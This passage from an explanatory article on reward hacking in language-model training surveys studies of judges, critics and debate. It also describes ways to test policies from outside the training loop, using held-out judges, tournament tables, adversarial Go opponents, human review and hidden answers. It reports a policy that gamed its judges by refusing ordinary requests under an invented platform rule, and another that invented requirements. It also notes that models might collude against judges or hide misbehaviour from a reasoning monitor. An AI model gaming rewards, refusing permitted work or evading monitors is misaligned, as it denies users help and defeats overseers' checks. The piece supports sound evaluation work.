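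None of the 12 pairings raised accuracy by more than four percentage points, so even the best judge only prevented harm. Using correct answers instead of a judge to reward the larger policy raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The same change did not clearly improve the smaller policy, so the judge may not have caused its flat accuracy.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with larger judges and medical questions. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts, and the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. With the weaker judge, the policy's score on an independent medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the stronger judge it was still rising at the end of training. But the panel still rejected some of the improvements that the stronger judge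 had credited, so using that judge reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

### When opposition protects the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for when a critic helps. They did not train any models, but had stronger ones solve programming and logic puzzles while weaker ones judged the answers. In one setup the stronger model only defended its answer, and in the other a critic also said whether it agreed.

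The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for correct answers stayed about the same. A reward needs this pattern because it widens the gap in approval between correct and wrong answers.

Two conditions held in the successful pairings and failed in the others. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked less on their own once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions before deployment, but caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

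Passing this test before training doesn't guarantee that a critic will remain useful. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree with a correct answer, whereas a critic in debate training loses reward by agreeing. Training can therefore teach it to dispute answers it could recognize as correct. Kenton and colleagues found that Bob could learn to classify solutions accurately when rewarded with the correct labels, but progress was slow when they rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the right verdict, possibly because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change.

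Debate may help human judges more than it helps some model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing from a single advocate did not improve it. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. The debaters had not trained against any of these judges, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would resist a critic trained for thousands of steps to persuade them.

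Opposed incentives protect a judge when true criticism persuades it more than false criticism does. A validator that checks one named fault nearly guarantees this if its checks are reliable. But when a judge reads arguments, harsh language or length may be as persuasive against correct answers as against wrong ones. Training will then teach the critic to use it, and both the critic and the policy will exploit the judge. Both sides must also keep trying to win, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

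This matters most for tasks where nobody can check the answer, because developers most need a judge there. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to recognise persuasive but unsound arguments on such tasks than in mathematics. But Kenton, Wells, Wu and their colleagues all trained their critics on mathematics, code or facts that a program could look up.

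## How to test a policy from outside its training loop

Developers who train a policy to write essays or give advice usually have no program that can check its output, and the training log is a poor substitute for one.

A rising reward, judge accuracy near chance and steady output length can occur with either real improvement or disguised hacking. In the earlier example where the discriminator received only the tone of an answer, the policy could become less truthful without changing the discriminator's score, its accuracy or the length of the answers. More signals from the same log won't help if they all depend on features that the hack leaves unchanged.

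### Held-out judges

The easiest outside measure is the score from a judge model that wasn't used in training. It can expose a hack that exploits a quirk of the training judge, such as scoring answers higher when they contain a certain phrase, because another model may not share the quirk. A trick that works on AI judges in general will also work on the new judge, so this test can't detect it.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trick of this kind. The researchers' gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then froze each judge and trained policies against it for up to 1,200 steps.

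Policies trained with judges that scored directly earned almost perfect rewards, but their gold scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the reward and the gold score both rose, so by the usual test these policies had avoided reward hacking.

The researchers then read about 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When a user asked for 350 words on personal habits, it cited a made-up platform rule against writing essays and added a note praising its own refusal. The other outputs they read followed the same pattern.

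The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. This second policy invented extra requirements for the user's request and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as genuine.

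The benchmark used a different judge, different prompts and a different scoring method from the first policy's training, but these changes were not enough to expose the trick. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the pattern didn't expose it either. Policies based on two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

Testing the training judges on a fixed set of answers gave no warning of reward hacking. For each training judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect, and the gold judge's final assessment of the policies trained against that training judge.

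| Training judge | Agreement | Final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Low |
| Direct scoring with the gold judge's criteria, 14 billion | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores, 8 billion | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, trained on the gold judge's own reasoning, 4 billion | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, trained on the gold judge's own reasoning, 8 billion | 89.3 | High |

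The gold judge gave high scores only to policies trained with judges that had learned from its written reasoning. Those judges may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards, so that the same outputs fooled both. That would not explain why GPT-4.1 was also fooled.

This study shows that a high score from a held-out AI judge, even one from a different developer, can't establish that a policy has avoided hacking. Claims about co-evolving rewards that depend only on such scores are therefore weaker than claims that human raters also support. The results don't show that updating a judge fails, because the training judges stayed fixed while the policies trained.

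Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies learned the trick late. Many experiments with co-evolving rewards stopped after a few hundred steps. That may be too early for a policy to learn a hack of this kind, though steps in different experiments aren't directly comparable.

### Past opponents

A single score for the final policy can't show whether training made steady progress or cycled through the same strategies. Coevolution researchers developed a test for this that needs only saved copies of the policy and the reward.

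Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced the method in 1995 for simulated pursuers and evaders. As Cartlidge describes it, the best individual of each generation competes against the best opponent from its own and every earlier generation. A grid of shaded squares shows the results. If newer individuals beat all the older opponents, and beat the oldest by the widest margin, the shading changes smoothly across the grid. Regular cycling produces diagonal stripes. Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament adds contests against opponents from later generations.

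Developers can build the same table for a language model. They save the policy and the judge at intervals, have every saved policy answer the same held-out prompts, and have every saved judge score every set of answers. With ten policies, ten judges and 200 prompts, this takes 2,000 answers and 20,000 verdicts. Miconi and Channon sampled every tenth generation out of 500, which cut the computation for their tournaments by a factor of 100. Sampling hides short cycles, and a cycle exactly as long as the gap between samples would look like no change, so uneven gaps are safer.

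#### Progress and cycling in a small table

Suppose that in each round the policy trains against the previous round's judge, and then the judge trains on the new policy's outputs. These two invented tables show the percentage of a policy's outputs that a judge mistakes for references. In the first run, each policy removes a real difference between its outputs and the references.

| Progress | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Average |
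|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Policy 2 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 24 |
| Policy 3 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Policy 4 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 58 |

In the second run, the policy alternates between two tricks, and each judge recognises only the trick it met last.

| Cycling | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
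| Policy 2 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Policy 3 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Policy 4 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The training logs of the two runs would be identical from the second round on. Each new policy fools the previous judge 60% of the time, and after the judge trains, the figure drops to 20%. The runs differ in the first column, where the improving policies score 20, 60, 70 and 80 against Judge 1 and the cycling ones score 20, 60, 20 and 60. Comparisons should stay within a column or use averages over the same set of judges, because a stricter judge lowers every policy's score.

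Real tables are rarely this tidy. Of 22 published plots that Cartlidge examined, eight showed smooth progress, four showed none and ten were an irregular patchwork. None had regular diagonal stripes. He then evolved players for rock-paper-scissors, a game bound to produce cycles. The stripes appeared when each player was a set of probabilities for the three moves. When the players were small programs that responded to their opponent's last move, the populations still cycled, but the plot was a patchwork similar to one that random drift could produce.

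A patchwork therefore suggests that progress isn't steady, but it doesn't show why. Cartlidge recommends adding plots designed for the particular task. For a language model, such a plot could show how often each known habit appears in each saved policy's answers. A habit that disappears and later returns is more direct evidence of cycling than a pattern of shading.

The table should also reach back to the start of training. In two of the four methods that Nolfi and Pagliuca compared, the final robots did steadily better the older their opponents were, but only going back four of the ten earlier phases. A test limited to recent opponents would have made progress look more consistent than it was.

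#### When an orderly table misleads

All the opponents in such a table come from one run, so it can't show general progress, as Miconi and Channon argued. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, give a mathematical reason to expect similar competitors to produce orderly results. They split contest outcomes into a part that a simple ranking explains and a part that consists of loops. If outcomes depend smoothly on the competitors' traits, halving the spread of those traits typically divides the squared size of the ranked part by about 4 and that of the looping part by about 16. Loops can survive when the population settles at certain kinds of equilibrium.

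Policies saved from one run are similar to each other. If the theorem carries over to them, their table may look like a clear ranking even though more varied policies would produce loops. Using judges from a separate run, trained from a different starting model, makes the test stricter. But if every judge receives only the tone of an answer, comparing more judges won't reveal that the answers have become less truthful.

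### Newly trained opponents

A stricter test is to freeze the finished policy and train a new opponent to find its weaknesses. The clearest results come from Go, where programs learn through self-play against an opponent that improves along with them, much as a co-evolving reward does. The rules of Go also determine the winner unambiguously.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more look-ahead search than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. With ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

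The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Like a healthy training log, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was misleading. It typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often did not show a loss coming until one move before the capture.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained the attack. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. After further training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

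Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo had by then trained on many more examples of the attack, and the original adversary never beat it. Retraining that adversary raised its win rate to 92%, with 8% of the computing power used to train the defended program. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which a program and an adversary took turns training against each other, and replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer in case the original design caused the vulnerability.

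The table shows how new adversaries did against these programs. The 27% figure comes from the project's web page *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the rest come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
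| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rate after nine rounds doesn't fall steadily with more search because some rows for the same program involve different adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. It had started from an early version of the original adversary, without access to the programs from the intermediate rounds. The 42% win rate belongs to the last adversary from the nine rounds. Defences therefore made attacks harder but didn't stop them. Most of the successful attacks were variations on capturing a ring of stones, although the adversary with the 91% win rate used a new trick.

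Tseng and colleagues also built a full table of results for saved programs against saved adversaries. With at least 16 visits per move, each program usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier adversaries. Each adversary did well against earlier programs. The table looked much like the progress example above, but the final program still lost to an adversary from outside the sequence.

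A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did relatively badly, but the last adversary later beat the programs from all three rounds, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training. Anyone reporting that a policy survived an attack should therefore also report how many attacks they tried and how much computing power each one used.

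#### Applying the test to language models

A policy trained against a discriminator can be tested by training a new discriminator to tell the finished policy's outputs from references the policy never trained on. The new discriminator should preferably be a larger model from another family. Suppose the old discriminator ended at 54% accuracy and the new one reaches 90% on fresh outputs. In that case, the old one was near chance because of its own limits, not because the policy had matched the references.

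A detectable difference isn't necessarily a fault, unlike a lost game of Go. The new discriminator might be relying on a harmless punctuation habit, so someone has to find out what it detected and decide whether it matters. Where there is a reliable way to check whether a fault is real, a critic that must name a fault gives a more useful answer.

### Human experts

People can notice problems that no one thought to measure. Liu and colleagues saw that the Llama policy was refusing to answer just by reading its outputs. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor GPT-4.1 had penalised the refusals. A small random sample is enough to find a fault that common, but rare faults require much more reading. If readers recognise every instance of a fault, the sample size needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is as follows:

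| Share of outputs with the fault | Outputs to read |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Readers don't recognise every instance, however. Go players had used KataGo to practise and to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before their adversary found it. Once known, the attack was easy to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start that would normally make beating a professional almost impossible.

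Experts are therefore better at confirming and explaining a weakness than at finding one unaided. They can also be worse than models at noticing subtle differences in style. In one case, scientists mistook more machine-written grant abstracts for real ones than outside models did. Giving experts a specific task, such as checking each factual claim against a source, helps more than only asking which of two texts they prefer. They may prefer a fluent text that contains a false claim, but they are more likely to catch the claim if they check it.

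### Hidden verifiable answers

When a program can check an answer, developers can keep the checker out of the reward and use it only for measurement. Cartlidge did this with sorting networks of 45 comparisons for lists of 13 items. During training, a network's score depended on how many of its current opponent's lists it sorted. Afterwards, Cartlidge measured the percentage of all possible lists the network sorted.

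The hidden test was exact and took little compute. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list, so the test needed only the $2^{13}=8{,}192$ such lists of length 13 instead of all six billion-plus orders of 13 different items.

A test outside the training contests revealed a failure that contest scores could not. Sorting networks coevolved with opponents, each of which was a set of 40 lists. When opponents scored more for each list a network failed to sort, and networks and opponents were paired at random, coevolution did not do significantly better than training on random lists until each population reached 100. Reduced virulence, which gives an opponent the highest score when the network fails to sort only some of its lists, produced significantly better networks, especially in small populations.

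In Rentschler and Roberts's self-judging experiment with a language model, checking against hidden answers revealed a late collapse in mathematical accuracy. This method is most reliable when developers measure accuracy throughout a run and continue well past the apparent peak.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on hidden problems weakens the test. Suppose 20 saved policies all have a true accuracy of 60%, and developers test each on a separate set of 200 problems. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will average around 66%, and the developers would report a gain that doesn't exist. They can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint with one set of hidden problems and reporting its accuracy on another.

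A test with hidden answers covers only what its checker tests. A policy can solve mathematics problems correctly while its essays get worse, and it can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. Some open-ended tasks can include a checkable part. For example, developers could ask a policy to summarise real laboratory results, then count the claims that the results don't support. That would catch invented findings but not a dull or badly organised summary.

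### Choosing and combining measures

The measures differ in cost as well as in what they can detect, so it makes sense to use them at different stages.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out AI judge | Hacks specific to the training judge | Tricks that work on many AI judges | Every checkpoint |
| Past judges from the same run | Forgetting and cycling | Faults that all the judges share | After training, on saved copies |
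| Newly trained opponent | Weaknesses that training never exposed | Weaknesses its own training fails to find | On the finished policy |
| Human experts | Unexpected or absurd behaviour, and false claims when they check them | Rare faults and fluent errors | Small samples throughout, more at the end |
| Hidden verifiable answers | Loss of correctness | Anything the checker doesn't test | Every checkpoint |

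Adding a second measure helps much only if it catches hacks that the first one misses. Suppose each of two AI judges misses 20% of hacks. If their errors are independent, together they miss 4%, but if they miss the same hacks, the figure stays at 20%. The reasoning-judge study suggests that AI judges can share many weaknesses, so pairing one with hidden answers or an expert's fact-check is likely to add more than a second AI judge would.

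A measure also has to stay out of training. Once developers add it to the reward, or keep adjusting the reward until the measure improves, the policy can start to exploit the measure's faults too. For instance, training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make misbehaviour harder to see. Developers who want to act on a test's results should keep a second, unused set of prompts, judges or answers.
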